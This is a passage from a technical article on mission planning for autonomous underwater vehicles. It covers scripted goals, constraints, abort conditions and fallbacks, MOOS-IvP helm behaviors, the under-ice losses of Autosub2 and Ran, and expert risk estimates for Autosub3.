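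The researchers also wrote a better, systematic search that records where the vehicle has been and backs out of dead ends, but it was harder to verify. Their first draft could repeat its opening step forever if that step kept failing. A later draft restarted the search when it should have backed up. They describe the final version, which has only five phases, as "far from obvious" even to them. Because it contains loops and unlimited memory, they could not test it exhaustively. They instead checked each transition and argued informally that the search always ends with the right answer in a bounded area.

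McGhee and colleagues generally keep the strategic level small and move complicated work down to the tactical level, where a failure or a time limit triggers the next branch. This keeps the top level testable, but the tests don't cover much of what could go wrong. The search-and-sample mission, for example, has no separate goal for the transit from launch to Area A. McGhee and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a serious omission and that it helps keep the number of cases at six. For a vehicle that must travel 1,000 kilometers to its station, the transit might take up much of the mission.

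### Predictable orders that officers can read

The best argument for scripts and branches is that people can know in advance what the vehicle will try next, because a given series of successes and failures always produces the same series of goals. Brutzman and colleagues want a senior mission specialist to formally approve the tested orders and accept legal responsibility for errors in them. They argue that a vehicle can do useful work without human-like judgment, and that its operators can answer for its conduct more easily if it has none.

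The researchers' experience with Phoenix had given them a reason to prefer explicit branches. Its strategic software started from rules and facts and tried to prove that there was a way to carry out the mission. The vehicle completed its missions in the water and was never lost, but the researchers could not test the reasoning exhaustively, and a contradiction among the rules could have made the vehicle behave unpredictably. They later concluded that the top level should consist of concrete states and transitions.

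Orders in this form should also be readable by officers who do not program. Each goal in the Prolog version contains recognizable phrases such as "Search Area A" and "Sample obtained", next to the number of the goal that follows. McGhee and colleagues were optimistic that mission specialists could learn to read such orders after brief training. This is plausible, but the reviewers in their tests were the people who had written the mission. A better trial would plant a few errors in the orders, give them to officers who had never seen them, and count how many errors the officers found. Diagrams may be easier still to read. MTEC's *Mission modeling planning, and execution module (M2PEM) systems and methods* describes a graphical planning system for users without programming expertise.

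Readable orders are also useful while they are still being written. During rehearsals, the researchers discovered that two mission versions they had thought identical were different, because only one included an explicit abort. They then had to consider what an abort should involve, such as sinking the vehicle or surfacing for recovery.

### Events without a branch

Branches express the parts of a commander's intent that take the form "if this happens, do that". They work well when the events are few, the vehicle can recognize them, and the right response does not depend much on what happened earlier. Examples include the loss of a sensor and another vehicle's failure to appear at a rendezvous.

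Responses that depend on history are harder to script. A commander might want the vehicle to skip the rendezvous if both searches have failed, since it would have nothing to report. The automaton cannot apply that rule with the five goals in the table, because the strategic level has no record of what happened in Area A by the time the vehicle finishes searching Area B. The planners would have to write two copies of the Area B search, one to follow a success in Area A and one to follow a failure. Each additional fact that affects a later decision can double the number of copies.

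Quantities are also hard to handle in a scripted plan. A vehicle that is two days late with 60 percent of its energy left may need a different plan from one that is on time with 30 percent. The strategic level does not use numbers, so planners must divide such conditions into categories and write a branch for each, or leave the trade-off to the tactical level. Software that replans at sea can compare the actual figures, but reviewers then have no fixed table to check before launch.

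Branches don't help with events that the planners did not foresee. If the submarines in the strait-watching mission switch to another channel, the vehicle still reaches its patrol area each day and listens for the required hours. Unless the planners defined prolonged silence as a failure, the tactical level reports success every day, and the vehicle follows the success branch to the next day's patrol in the same channel.

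## Constraints that hold throughout the mission

Some of a commander's wishes apply throughout the mission. For example, a commander may want the vehicle to keep out of a neighboring country's waters during the transit, the patrol and the trip home, whichever branch of the plan it takes. Planners write such wishes as constraints, which are conditions that must stay true while the vehicle pursues a goal.

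### What makes a rule a constraint

A constraint stays in force for as long as it applies, unlike a goal, which ends when the vehicle reaches it. A constraint is also stricter than a preference: the software may depart from "cruise at 60 meters if possible" for a good reason, but not from "never go below 200 meters." An abort condition, when triggered, ends all or part of the mission and starts a fallback action such as surfacing. Planners can turn a depth limit into an abort condition by specifying what happens after a breach, or they can have the software rule out greater depths.

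*A Deeper Dive Into Behaviors*, a lecture at MIT (Benjamin, 2026), describes a maximum-depth behavior with an optional tolerance. With a maximum of 200 meters and a tolerance of 40, the software discourages depths between 200 and 240 meters and forbids anything deeper. The stated maximum is then a preference, and the constraint is 240 meters. A commander who approved "maximum depth 200 meters" should know that the vehicle may go to 230.

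### What constraints limit

| Subject | Example | How the vehicle judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay inside a drawn boundary | Estimated position |
| Depth and height above the seabed | No deeper than 310 meters, no closer to the bottom than 10 | Pressure sensor and downward-looking sonar |
| Time | Finish within six hours | Clock |
| Energy | Keep enough to get home | Battery reading and a forecast of the trip |
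| Navigation accuracy | Position error under 500 meters | The software's estimate of its error |
| Distance from other vessels | Stay 1,000 meters from any ship | Estimated bearing and range |
| Equipment health | All safety equipment works | Self-tests and status reports |

Vehicle software often has ready-made settings for the limits that are easiest to measure. *OperationalLimits*, from the Portuguese underwater robotics laboratory LSTS, has fields for area, depth, height above the seabed, speed and vertical rate. *Deprecated/Engineering/depthLimit.xml*, a retired test mission from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI), also sets a minimum distance from shore of three kilometers and includes a reminder to set the vehicle's stop and abort depths separately.

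Setting both a maximum depth and a minimum height above the seabed protects the vehicle from errors in the chart. In a mission script from MBARI (2011), the vehicle crosses water 71 meters deep with a maximum depth of 66 meters and a minimum height of 6.5 meters. The height limit takes effect first, at a depth of 64.5 meters. If the bottom were really at 80 meters, the depth limit would take effect first, at 66 meters.

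Energy is harder to limit with a fixed number, because the amount the vehicle needs depends on where it is. If it draws a power of *A* + *kU*³ at speed *U*, as before, a trip home of distance *d* against a current *c* takes

*E*ₕ = *d*(*A* + *kU*³) / (*U* − *c*).

A vehicle traveling through the water at 0.8 meters per second against a current of 0.2 meters per second uses a third more energy to get home than it would in still water. The software has to keep the remaining energy above *E*ₕ, the energy needed to get home, plus a reserve, and recalculate *E*ₕ as the vehicle moves. Because the current on the way home is a forecast, the vehicle can satisfy the constraint at every check and still run short of energy.

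### The six constraints of the search-and-sample mission

The Naval Postgraduate School's search-and-sample mission has six constraints:

1. Navigation stays accurate within acceptable limits.
2. All safety equipment is fully functional.
3. All mission systems are operational.
4. The vehicle stays at least 1,000 meters to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 meters deep.
5. The vehicle can detect surface contacts (ships and boats) within 5,000 meters.
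6. The vehicle stays at least 1,000 meters from any surface contact it detects.

The researchers attach these constraints to the mission's goals by adding two things to their automaton: a set of constraints *C*, and a function τ that gives the subset of *C* in force in each state. The rules on navigation, safety equipment and detection apply during every goal. The rule on mission systems applies only during the searches and the sampling. The shipping-lane rule stops applying on the way home, presumably because the vehicle may have to cross a lane or shallow water to reach its recovery position.

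**Navigation accuracy.** The software can only estimate a submerged vehicle's position error, which may reach a kilometer after 100 kilometers of dead reckoning. Benjamin (2024) describes a behavior that makes the vehicle surface at intervals and wait for a satellite fix, for up to 600 seconds in the example, before diving again. If no fix arrives, the vehicle dives without correcting its position error. Planners also have to replace "acceptable limits" on that error with a number.

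The vehicle can run self-tests and read status reports, but it cannot fully test some of its safety equipment. For example, it can check the circuit that releases an emergency drop weight, but testing the release itself would mean losing the weight.

**Mission systems.** Self-tests work here too, but the rule is broader than necessary. If the sampling device breaks after the vehicle has taken its sample, the rule still stops the search of Area B, where the vehicle takes no samples. Listing the required equipment separately for each goal would avoid this.

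**Shipping lanes.** The vehicle can measure its depth more reliably than its distance from a lane. A pressure sensor measures depth directly, but the distance has to be calculated from a chart and an estimated position. If that position may be off by a kilometer, the vehicle has to stay an estimated two kilometers from the lane to be sure it is at least one kilometer away.

**Distance from contacts.** The vehicle needs to know the range to each ship, but listening gives direction more readily than range. Passing ships do not answer acoustic queries, and tracking can be unreliable even with a target that does. MBARI's software for tracking a target by querying its acoustic modem has a setting to ignore the first few fixes, because the bearing can be wrong just after the vehicle leaves the surface.

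A slow vehicle may also be unable to obey the distance rule. Suppose it detects a ship 5,000 meters away that is heading straight for it at 10 meters per second. If the vehicle moves aside at 0.9 meters per second, Autosub's top cruising speed, the ship passes about 450 meters away. The vehicle would need to move at about 2 meters per second to keep the required 1,000 meters. Planners could let the vehicle dive under the ship instead, but they would have to write that exception into the rule.

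The researchers also wrote a check that software can apply before launch. A vehicle qualifies for a mission only if, for each constraint, it has a feature that can test that constraint. The check catches a vehicle with no sonar, but a person must declare what the sonar can test, and that declaration is hardest to justify for the detection rule.

### An empty sea or a deaf sensor

If the vehicle detects no ships for six hours, the sea may be empty or the sonar may have failed. The distance rule offers no protection if the sonar has failed, because it covers only detected contacts, so a vehicle that detects nothing always complies with it.

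Self-tests catch some failures. A working hydrophone (an underwater microphone) always picks up some noise from waves or the vehicle's own propeller, so a flat signal points to a fault. But a hydrophone that picks up a propeller two meters away may still be unable to detect a ship 5,000 meters away.

Detection also depends on the ship and the water. Sonar engineers calculate a signal excess in decibels,

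*SE* = *SL* − *TL* − (*NL* − *DI*) − *DT*,

where *SL* is the loudness of the ship, *TL* the loss on the way, *NL* the background noise, *DI* the sonar's ability to reject noise from other directions, and *DT* the margin it needs for a detection. Detection becomes likely when the excess is above zero. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the loss grows by 20 log₁₀ 5, or about 14 decibels, between 1,000 and 5,000 meters. A boat that the vehicle can only just detect at 1,000 meters would have to be 14 decibels louder for the vehicle to detect it at 5,000. Probably no passive sonar on such a vehicle could satisfy the rule for a sailing boat with its engine off.

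Planners can replace the rule with one the vehicle can evaluate, such as "the estimated detection range for a cargo ship of a stated loudness stays above 5,000 meters". The software can calculate that range from the measured background noise and a stored model of the water. A storm could then break the constraint even if the sonar were working perfectly, and it should, because the vehicle would be less able to detect ships.

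Knowledge of local traffic also helps in judging whether silence means the sonar has failed. Suppose that when a silence begins, there is a 1 percent chance that the sonar has failed without the self-test detecting it, and that a working sonar has an even chance of detecting a ship in any given hour. After *n* silent hours, the odds of a failure are (0.01 / 0.99) × 2ⁿ. After seven hours, failure is more likely than not. If a working sonar would detect a ship in only one hour out of 50, it takes about nine and a half days of silence to reach that point.

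A rule based on silence also causes false alarms. In the busy area, a working sonar would have a silent spell of at least seven hours about twice in a three-week patrol, just by chance. Somebody has to decide whether detecting a failed sonar within hours is worth two needless interruptions.

### When two constraints collide

Suppose the vehicle is 1,200 meters from a shipping lane in water 25 meters deep, with orders to stay at least 10 meters above the seabed. It can go no deeper than 15 meters, so it can obey the shipping-lane rule only by staying at least 1,000 meters from the lane. A trawler then approaches from the other side. The vehicle can back away for 200 meters, but going any farther would break the shipping-lane rule. Once the trawler is less than 2,000 meters from the lane, no point directly between them satisfies both rules. The vehicle might escape sideways, but a trawler towing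 its nets at 2 meters per second is more than twice as fast as the vehicle.

A branch for constraint violations specifies the vehicle's next goal, but the vehicle still needs a heading and depth for the next minute.

Before launch, planners have to rank the limits and decide how far the vehicle may relax each one. The ranking should include every limit, even those that seem unrelated to the conflict. Here, the best answer may be to reduce the clearance above the seabed from 10 meters to 5. The vehicle could then dive to 20 meters, which satisfies the shipping-lane rule at any distance from the lane, and keep backing away from the trawler. Planners who ranked only the lane against the trawler would miss this option. Whether 5 meters is safe depends on the seabed and on how well the vehicle holds its depth.

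Planners can find many of these conflicts on a chart. If the vehicle must stay at least 10 meters above the seabed, it can dive to 20 meters only where the water is at least 30 meters deep. Planners can mark the shallower stretches near shipping lanes and route the vehicle around them.

A less obvious conflict arises when the vehicle needs to surface for a navigation fix near a lane, where it must stay at least 20 meters deep. If its position error has grown to 1,500 meters, it may be unable to tell whether it is near a lane without surfacing. Planning a fix before each approach to a lane would avoid the problem.

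### The operating-region behavior in MOOS-IvP

*The OpRegionV24 Behavior* (Benjamin) documents how MOOS-IvP, the open-source autonomy package, enforces limits on area, time, depth and height above the seabed. Planners normally keep this behavior running in every phase of a mission. The version Benjamin and colleagues described in 2013 only monitored the limits and stopped the vehicle after a breach. The current version, introduced in 2024, can also steer the vehicle back.

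The behavior uses three nested boundaries. The innermost, the core polygon, marks the intended operating area and does not affect steering. If the vehicle crosses the next boundary, the save polygon, the behavior tries to turn the vehicle around. If the vehicle also crosses the outermost boundary, the halt polygon, the behavior calls an all-stop, which normally commands zero speed and zero depth.

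Several times a minute or more, the behavior compares the mission time, depth, height and halt polygon with their limits, in that order. Any breach leads to an all-stop. If all four are within limits, it checks the save polygon. When the vehicle is outside that polygon, the behavior produces an objective function, a score for each possible heading and speed. The heading part is

*u*(θ) = 100 × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*(θ)) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ),

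where *r*(θ) is the distance back to the polygon on heading θ, and *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the longest and shortest such distances. The shortest way back scores 100, and headings that miss the polygon score zero. Heading and a moderate speed, by default 1 meter per second, count equally at first. Once the vehicle points toward the polygon, heading gets 95 percent of the weight.

Several details could surprise a planner:

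- The limits on time, depth and height are off unless someone sets them, and an omission looks the same as a deliberate choice.
- By default, the halt polygon has no effect until the vehicle has been inside it for one second. This allows a launch from outside the area, but a vehicle that goes astray on the way there never triggers it.
- The vehicle must be outside the halt polygon for half a second before the behavior declares a breach. Benjamin added such delays because false position readings used to be fairly common.
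- Each polygon must be convex, with no inward bends. The boundary around a winding strait therefore has to include some water, or land, outside the strait.

The sample settings put the save line 5 meters and the halt line 15 meters beyond the core. Those margins suit a small craft with satellite positioning. A submerged vehicle with a position error of one kilometer could be far outside all three polygons while its software calculates a position in the middle. For a long mission, the margins must allow for the largest position error the planners expect and the room the vehicle needs to turn.

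The vehicle's front seat usually enforces depth and time limits too. Benjamin suggests making the mission software's limits stricter than the front seat's, so that the mission software can correct the vehicle's course before the front seat stops it.

### Checks for stale data

All these limits depend on up-to-date readings. In MOOS-IvP, a planner can give any behavior a list of variables and a maximum age for their values. With the setting "NAV_X, NAV_Y, 5.0", the helm, the program that chooses heading, speed and depth, calls an all-stop if either position coordinate is more than five seconds old. A separate setting rejects messages whose time stamps differ from the helm's clock by more than a limit, which is 60 seconds by default. The minimum-height behavior has its own check and by default halts the vehicle if its height reading is missing or stale.

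Checking the age of sensor data detects a sensor that has stopped reporting, but not one that keeps reporting the wrong value. For example, a sonar that can no longer receive sound will pass the check if its software still sends "no contacts" every second.

Sonar software that reports only when it detects a ship causes the opposite problem. When there are no ships to detect, its last report grows old, and an age limit on contact reports would stop a healthy vehicle. Planners can avoid this by having the sonar send a regular status message and applying the age limit to that message instead. The message should include the latest self-test result and the measured background noise as some evidence that the sonar is still working.

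MIT's *Mods Recap by Date* lists a June 2025 repair to the helm, which had failed to delete behaviors tied to stale contacts. This fault could presumably leave a vehicle steering around a ship that was no longer there.

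## Abort conditions and what the vehicle does after an abort

Planners write abort conditions for situations in which equipment failure or conditions at sea prevent a vehicle from staying within its constraints. An abort condition has three parts. The trigger is a reading or event that starts the process, such as water inside the hull. The confirmation is the further evidence the software needs before it acts, such as the same reading from a second sensor. The fallback action is what the vehicle does next.

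A commander who asks for an abort "if the vehicle leaks" has specified only the trigger. Someone else then decides how much evidence of a leak the software needs before aborting and where the vehicle goes afterward. On a secret patrol, surfacing because of a faulty leak sensor could do more harm than a slow leak.

Any of the three parts can cause trouble, as happened with Autosub3, an earlier and much heavier research vehicle from the National Oceanography Centre. Its fault log appears in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007). On one dive, the trigger worked correctly, but the plan lacked a depth command, and the vehicle aborted at 50 meters for being too deep. On another, the vehicle circled at 1,180 meters, beyond the 500-meter range of the operators' acoustic data link, until a timer ran out and it surfaced. On a third, the abort unit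 lost contact with the depth controller for 403 seconds, so only a very long confirmation period would have prevented the abort.

When operators cancelled a homing run, the vehicle's fallback should have been to stay where it was, but it continued on its last heading until they stopped it by acoustic command, 500 meters from shore. Someone new to the configuration software had left the default action unset. On a long mission, no operator would be close enough to send that command, so planners need a second fallback with its own timer in case the first one fails.

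### Five fallbacks in three places

Most aborts end in one of five actions. The table compares them in three places where a long-endurance vehicle might get into trouble.

| Fallback | Under an ice shelf | In a shipping lane | Near a hostile vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | The ice traps the vehicle and blocks its radio | A ship may hit it | The crew may see and seize it |
| Hold position | It uses up energy where nobody can reach it | Fairly safe if deep enough | It stays within detection range |
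| Rest on the seabed | Recovery is nearly impossible unless it can lift off again | Safe from hulls, but not from anchors or trawls | Quiet, but divers or a salvage ship may find it |
| Return | Often the best choice, if navigation works and the route stays open | It leaves the lane, but may cross other traffic | The vessel may follow it to the recovery point |
| Stop the motor | It floats up to the ice or sinks | It may drift up into traffic | Quiet, but it may drift to the surface |

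Vehicles usually surface after an abort because this works well in open water. Engineers at International Submarine Engineering, a Canadian vehicle builder, explain in Marine Technology News' *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)* that a slightly buoyant vehicle with a drop weight can float up in an emergency. But this failed in a continental shelf trial described in the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*. A faulty altimeter let Autosub2 plow into soft mud, and so much sediment collected in its nose that it could not rise after dropping its weight.

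Some vehicles can check for ice before they surface. *Enabling Under Ice Glider Operations* (Wang, 2026) describes a back-seat computer and an upward-looking altimeter for underwater gliders, which travel by changing their buoyancy. The system is designed to bring a glider up only where the water above is free of ice. Beneath an ice shelf, the nearest open water may be tens of kilometers away.

Holding position usually means circling, because most AUVs steer with fins that need water flowing past them. Holding position makes sense if the danger will pass or help will come. For one Arctic project, Canadian engineers gave their vehicles adjustable ballast so the vehicles could park under the ice until a tethered robot fetched them. If no help is coming, the vehicle needs a time limit and another action to take when the limit expires.

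A vehicle on the seabed makes little noise and uses almost no energy for propulsion. However, the water must be shallower than the vehicle's crush depth, and the vehicle must be able to leave the bottom again. Planners must also decide whether its emergency beacon should transmit, because anyone else listening could also use the signal to find it.

Returning requires more equipment to be working than any other abort response. The Canadian engineers note that under ice, the safest way back may be the way the vehicle came, even if a shorter route exists, because the vehicle has already traveled through that water. But a passable route can later become blocked. *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (Pebody, 2008) reports that on August 22, 2004, Autosub2 was on its way back from a 144-kilometer mission off northeast Greenland when it met a deep ridge of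 ice that had drifted across its planned route.

No fallback is safe in all three places, so the right one depends on where the vehicle is when the trigger occurs. Planners can give each phase of the mission its own fallback for each trigger. In the strait-watching mission, the vehicle might surface immediately if it leaks in the open ocean, but head out to sea first if it leaks in the strait. Six phases and five triggers make 30 entries, few enough for a commander to read and approve. The entries for hostile vessels are the hardest to use, because the vehicle may be unable to tell a warship from a freighter. Planners can remove the need for that judgment by marking areas on the chart where the vehicle must not surface for any reason.

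### All-stop and the standby helm

The fallback in MOOS-IvP is the all-stop, the same command for zero speed and zero depth that follows a breach of the operating-region limits. Benjamin and colleagues list four reasons for one:

- No behavior is active.
- The active behaviors have left a required choice, such as depth, unmade.
- An operator has taken manual control.
- A behavior has reported an error, such as not knowing the vehicle's position.

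The helm publishes the reason for each all-stop. A routine stop at the surface for a satellite fix can also count as an all-stop, and other programs can use the published reason to tell it from a fault.

When an abort stops the motor, a buoyant vehicle floats up and a heavy one sinks. Operators need to check which their vehicle will do before a mission under ice or in deep water, because the abort command is the same wherever the vehicle is operating.

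By default, the helm keeps running after an all-stop, so the vehicle can presumably continue if the missing data comes back. Planners can instead set the helm to park, in which case it stops consulting its behaviors until an operator or another program releases it. Parking suits a trial with people watching, but on a vehicle alone for weeks, a position reading missing for a few seconds could end the mission.

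An all-stop also requires a working helm. Operators usually arrange for the vehicle to halt and surface if the helm fails, but Benjamin and colleagues consider that unacceptable under ice. Their alternative is a standby helm, a second copy of the program with a simpler, more cautious mission, such as going to a safe place for recovery.

The main helm sends a heartbeat message in every decision cycle, for example four times a second. The standby helm reads the same incoming data but issues no commands. If it receives no heartbeat for *N* seconds, a limit set by the planners, it takes control at once and keeps it for the rest of the mission.

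A crash is fairly simple to handle because the main helm is no longer running. A helm that hangs during a calculation may resume. It then finishes its interrupted cycle and issues one outdated command. In its next cycle it detects the standby helm's heartbeat, commands an all-stop and disables itself. The standby helm's later commands replace both the outdated command and the all-stop. The design assumes that the vehicle can tolerate a stray command.

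The wait of *N* seconds is a confirmation period, which Benjamin and colleagues suggest should last at least two seconds because a heavy calculation can delay a working helm. If *N* is too short, a brief delay permanently ends a three-week patrol and sends the vehicle home. A slow vehicle in deep water can wait longer, because at 0.9 meters per second it travels only 27 meters in 30 seconds.

The standby helm starts its own mission from the beginning. If both helms have the same list of waypoints and the main one fails halfway through, the standby helm steers back to the first waypoint. Its mission therefore has to work from anywhere on the route, and heading straight to the recovery point may not work if a headland is in the way.

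Both helms run the same program and exchange data through the same message hub, so a bug in the program could stop both, and the standby helm does not help if the hub fails. As of 2013, Benjamin and colleagues had never seen a helm crash or hang in the field, so the evidence that the standby helm can take over came from simulated failures.

### False aborts and missed aborts

A sensitive trigger causes false aborts, and a cautious one misses real faults. Long missions make false aborts more of a problem, because the vehicle has more hours in which to have one. If they occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one in *T* hours is

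*P* = 1 − *e*^(−λ*T*).

A vehicle that averages 0.001 false aborts per hour, or one every six weeks, has about a 51 percent chance of at least one false abort in 30 days (720 hours). At 0.0001 per hour, the chance is about 7 percent.

Autosub3 was far from either rate. Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, counted 67 faults of all kinds, on average 5.4 hours apart, which implies about 360 hours of running. The fault log includes at least five unplanned aborts or surfacings. At that rate, a 30-day mission would have about ten. Many of these runs were trials meant to expose faults, and newer vehicles have completed voyages of several weeks, so the figure is no guide to current equipment. It does indicate how much a vehicle may have to improve between its first trials and a month-long unattended mission.

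A low false-abort rate is also hard to demonstrate. Keeping the chance of a false abort in 30 days to 5 percent requires a rate of about 0.00007 per hour. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would take around 42,000 hours, or nearly five years, of running without a false abort.

Planners can reduce false aborts by requiring confirmation, but a stricter rule may miss real faults. Suppose a vehicle has three leak detectors. Each has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm in any hour and a 5 percent chance of missing a real leak. If the detectors fail independently, the rules compare as follows.

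| Abort when | Chance of a false abort in 30 days | Chance of missing a real leak |
|---|---|---|
| The only detector fitted signals a leak | 51% | 5% |
| Any one of three does | 88% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three do in the same hour | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| All three do in the same hour | Less than 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring two of three detectors to agree is better on both counts than using a single detector. The advantage shrinks if one cause can affect several detectors. Bad joints in Autosub3's wiring harnesses disrupted its internal network and caused an abort. Three detectors on one bad harness might all give the same wrong reading.

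The right balance also depends on the cost of aborting. Write *p* for the probability that the fault is real, *C* for the cost of the fallback and *V* for the cost of ignoring a real fault. If the fallback costs the same whether or not the fault is real, and prevents the loss when it is, the vehicle should abort when

*p* > *C* / *V*.

Suppose the commander values the vehicle as much as 500 days of patrol, and ignoring a real leak would destroy it. In open water, where surfacing loses one day of patrol, the vehicle should abort if the chance of a leak is above 0.2 percent. Near a hostile vessel, surfacing might carry a one-in-five chance of losing the vehicle, which is equivalent to losing 100 days of patrol, so the threshold rises to 20 percent. Under an ice shelf, trying to surface is about as bad as the leak, so no evidence of a leak would justify it.

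An engineer can do this arithmetic, but the commander has to supply the values. Someone who sets one threshold for the whole mission has implicitly decided that surfacing is equally harmful everywhere.

### Two vehicles that never came back

On February 16, 2005, Autosub2 stopped during its second mission beneath the Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf. It was under about 250 meters of ice, some 15 kilometers from open water, and its operators never recovered it. MarineLink reports that the operators heard its emergency beacon and took it as a sign that the vehicle had aborted its mission.

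*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) concludes that an abort command and a loss of power were equally likely causes. The board of inquiry could not examine the vehicle, so it estimated the likelihood of different failures. Either way, the buoyant vehicle would have ended up against the ice, so an abort meant to save it would have trapped it there.

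The board estimated a 52 percent probability that the original fault arose during manufacture or assembly, 25 percent during maintenance, 14 percent during design and 7 percent during operations. Better abort rules would not have prevented most of these faults, though a different fallback might have let the vehicle survive some of them. The board also criticized the team for having no formal procedure for assessing risk.

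The Swedish vehicle Ran disappeared in early February 2024 on the last planned dive of an expedition. Its operators had programmed a route beneath the ice to a meeting point in open water, and they had no continuous contact with it along the way. When Ran did not appear, the crew searched with acoustic equipment, a helicopter and drones, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration says the vehicle is "very likely still deep under Dotson Ice Shelf".

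The cause of Ran's loss is unknown. The project leader, Anna Wåhlin, suspected that Ran had run into trouble and that something had then kept it from getting out. It may have aborted, hit the ice or lost its way, so little can be learned from the case about any particular abort rule. This is a lasting problem with missions under ice, because the evidence of why a fallback failed usually disappears with the vehicle.

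### Expert estimates of the risk to Autosub3

After losing Autosub2, the National Oceanography Centre had to decide whether to send Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. Too few vehicles had worked under ice shelves for ordinary statistics. Griffiths and Trembanis knew of only two that had tried by 2007, and both had been unable to return, so they proposed asking experts instead.

Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, asked ten specialists about 63 faults from Autosub3's history. Eight of them directly estimated the probability that each fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Averaged over faults and experts, the estimates were about 2, 3, 11 and 26 percent, respectively.

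The experts disagreed widely. For the ice shelf, one expert's estimates averaged 7 percent and another's 39 percent. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about backup systems. Near the coast, one expert thought a stray vehicle might wash up on a beach and be found, while others expected it to hit rocks or a ship. Brito and colleagues kept separate optimistic and pessimistic groups for this reason.

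The estimated chance of losing the vehicle after an abort depended heavily on location. Autosub3 had aborted to the surface in open water after two network failures, and its crew had recovered it. The pessimistic group estimated that the same two events under an ice shelf would carry an 84 and a 76 percent chance of loss. The optimistic group put the second at 73 percent but rated the first much lower.

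Brito and Griffiths combined the experts' judgments into a survival curve, which estimates the chance that the vehicle is still safe after a given distance. Each fault lowers the curve at the distance where it occurred, by an amount that depends on how dangerous the experts judged it. The estimated chance of loss ranged from 26 to 96 percent across the four versions of the Antarctic campaign under consideration. The center's director had agreed to accept a chance of between 10 and 23 percent, depending on how much science each version offered.

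The team reduced the estimates in two ways. Engineers redesigned a faulty actuator, and the planners added a monitoring distance, a stretch at the start of each mission where the crew could still recover the vehicle. In the optimistic model, the chance of survival under an ice shelf fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometers and by only 2 in the next 70. If *S*(*x*) is the chance of surviving to distance *x*, a vehicle that has already covered 30 kilometers safely will reach 100 with probability

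*S*(100) / *S*(30) ≈ 0.88 / 0.90 ≈ 0.98.

The planners chose monitoring distances of 28 to 48 kilometers to bring all four estimates down to the director's limits, so the resulting match does not show that the model was accurate.

Autosub3 went under the glacier in January 2009, and its first three science missions succeeded. On the fourth, its collision avoidance failed 55 kilometers inside the ice shelf, and it struck the ice and damaged its nose. The software aborted the mission, and the vehicle navigated to the meeting point in open water. If it had been programmed to surface after an abort, it would probably have been trapped under the ice.

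Three of the center's own experts estimated a 58 percent chance that the fault on that mission would lead to the loss of the vehicle. After adding these judgments to the model, Brito and Griffiths estimated a 9 percent risk of loss for two further missions to map a ridge the vehicle had discovered. The director approved the missions, and both succeeded. One safe campaign is weak support for the estimates, since a vehicle with a 20 percent chance of loss would still return four times out of five.

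A naval commander could state an acceptable chance of loss in the same way, and planners could check each fallback against it. But they would need new judgments, because none of the four environments included anyone trying to find the vehicle.

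## Priorities among competing objectives in MOOS-IvP

On most days of a patrol, nothing has failed and no limit is close, but the vehicle still has to balance several objectives. In the strait-watching mission, it has to follow its patrol route, keep away from ships, stay deep and save energy, and no single course is best for all four. A script handles these objectives one at a time, whereas MOOS-IvP, the open-source autonomy package, scores possible courses against all of them and chooses the one with the highest weighted total. The weights express the commander's priorities.

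Benjamin (2002), in *Interval Programming*, traces the method to a project that modeled the decisions of a US Navy submarine captain so that software could advise the captain in complicated situations. No general model of that kind existed, mainly because a captain weighs so many considerations at once in uncertain surroundings. Software for an uncrewed vehicle has to weigh them too, but nobody is on board to reject a bad answer.

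### Why behaviors conflict

In 1986, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed dividing a robot's control among behaviors, each using only the sensor data it needs, instead of planning every action from one complete model of the world. On an underwater vehicle, one behavior might steer toward a waypoint, another avoid collisions and a third hold depth. A robot built this way can react quickly, and engineers can add a behavior without rewriting the others. But each behavior covers only one aspect of the mission, so the behaviors often call for different actions.

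Brooks resolved conflicts between behaviors by letting one take control and ignoring the rest. Benjamin objects that this can miss a good compromise. If the avoidance behavior's first choice is to turn 90 degrees away from a ship, the software does not consider a 45-degree turn that is almost as safe and keeps the vehicle closer to its route. Other designers averaged the behaviors' first choices, which can be worse. If one behavior steers left around an anchored ship and another steers right, the average course leads straight into the ship.

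In MOOS-IvP, each behavior supplies an objective function that scores the alternatives as well as its first choice, because first choices alone give the software too little information to find a compromise. The function can score heading and speed together, because the best value of one may depend on the other. Benjamin gives the example of a land vehicle that tips over if it turns sharply at high speed. If the software picks the highest speed first, it can then choose only gentle turns, even if a slower, sharper turn would have been better overall.

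### One cycle of the helm

MOOS, the Mission Oriented Operating Suite, is a set of programs that exchange data through a central database. Each message contains a variable's name and value, such as a speed of 2.2, and goes to every program that has subscribed to that variable. One of these programs, the IvP Helm, chooses the vehicle's heading, speed and depth. IvP stands for interval programming, the method the helm uses to combine objective functions.

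The helm repeats the same cycle about one to four times a second, as Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues (2010), in *Nested Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles with MOOS-IvP*, explain:

1. The helm reads new messages, such as the vehicle's position and the latest sonar contacts, and stores them where every behavior can use the same data.
2. It works out the current mode, such as "patrolling" or "returning", from rules that the planners wrote.
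3. It checks which behaviors meet their run conditions and asks those behaviors for objective functions. A collision-avoidance behavior may return none if the nearest ship is far away.
4. It finds the combination of heading, speed and depth with the highest weighted score.
5. It publishes that decision, which another program passes to the front seat.

The helm publishes its heading, speed and depth commands on every iteration, even if they have not changed for five minutes. Otherwise, another program might treat the last command as stale and override the helm.

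Behaviors cannot use each other's scores during a cycle, so the order in which the helm queries them doesn't matter. A behavior can still influence the next cycle by posting a message. For example, a behavior that has finished its route can post a variable that activates the behavior that brings the vehicle home.

### The weighted sum

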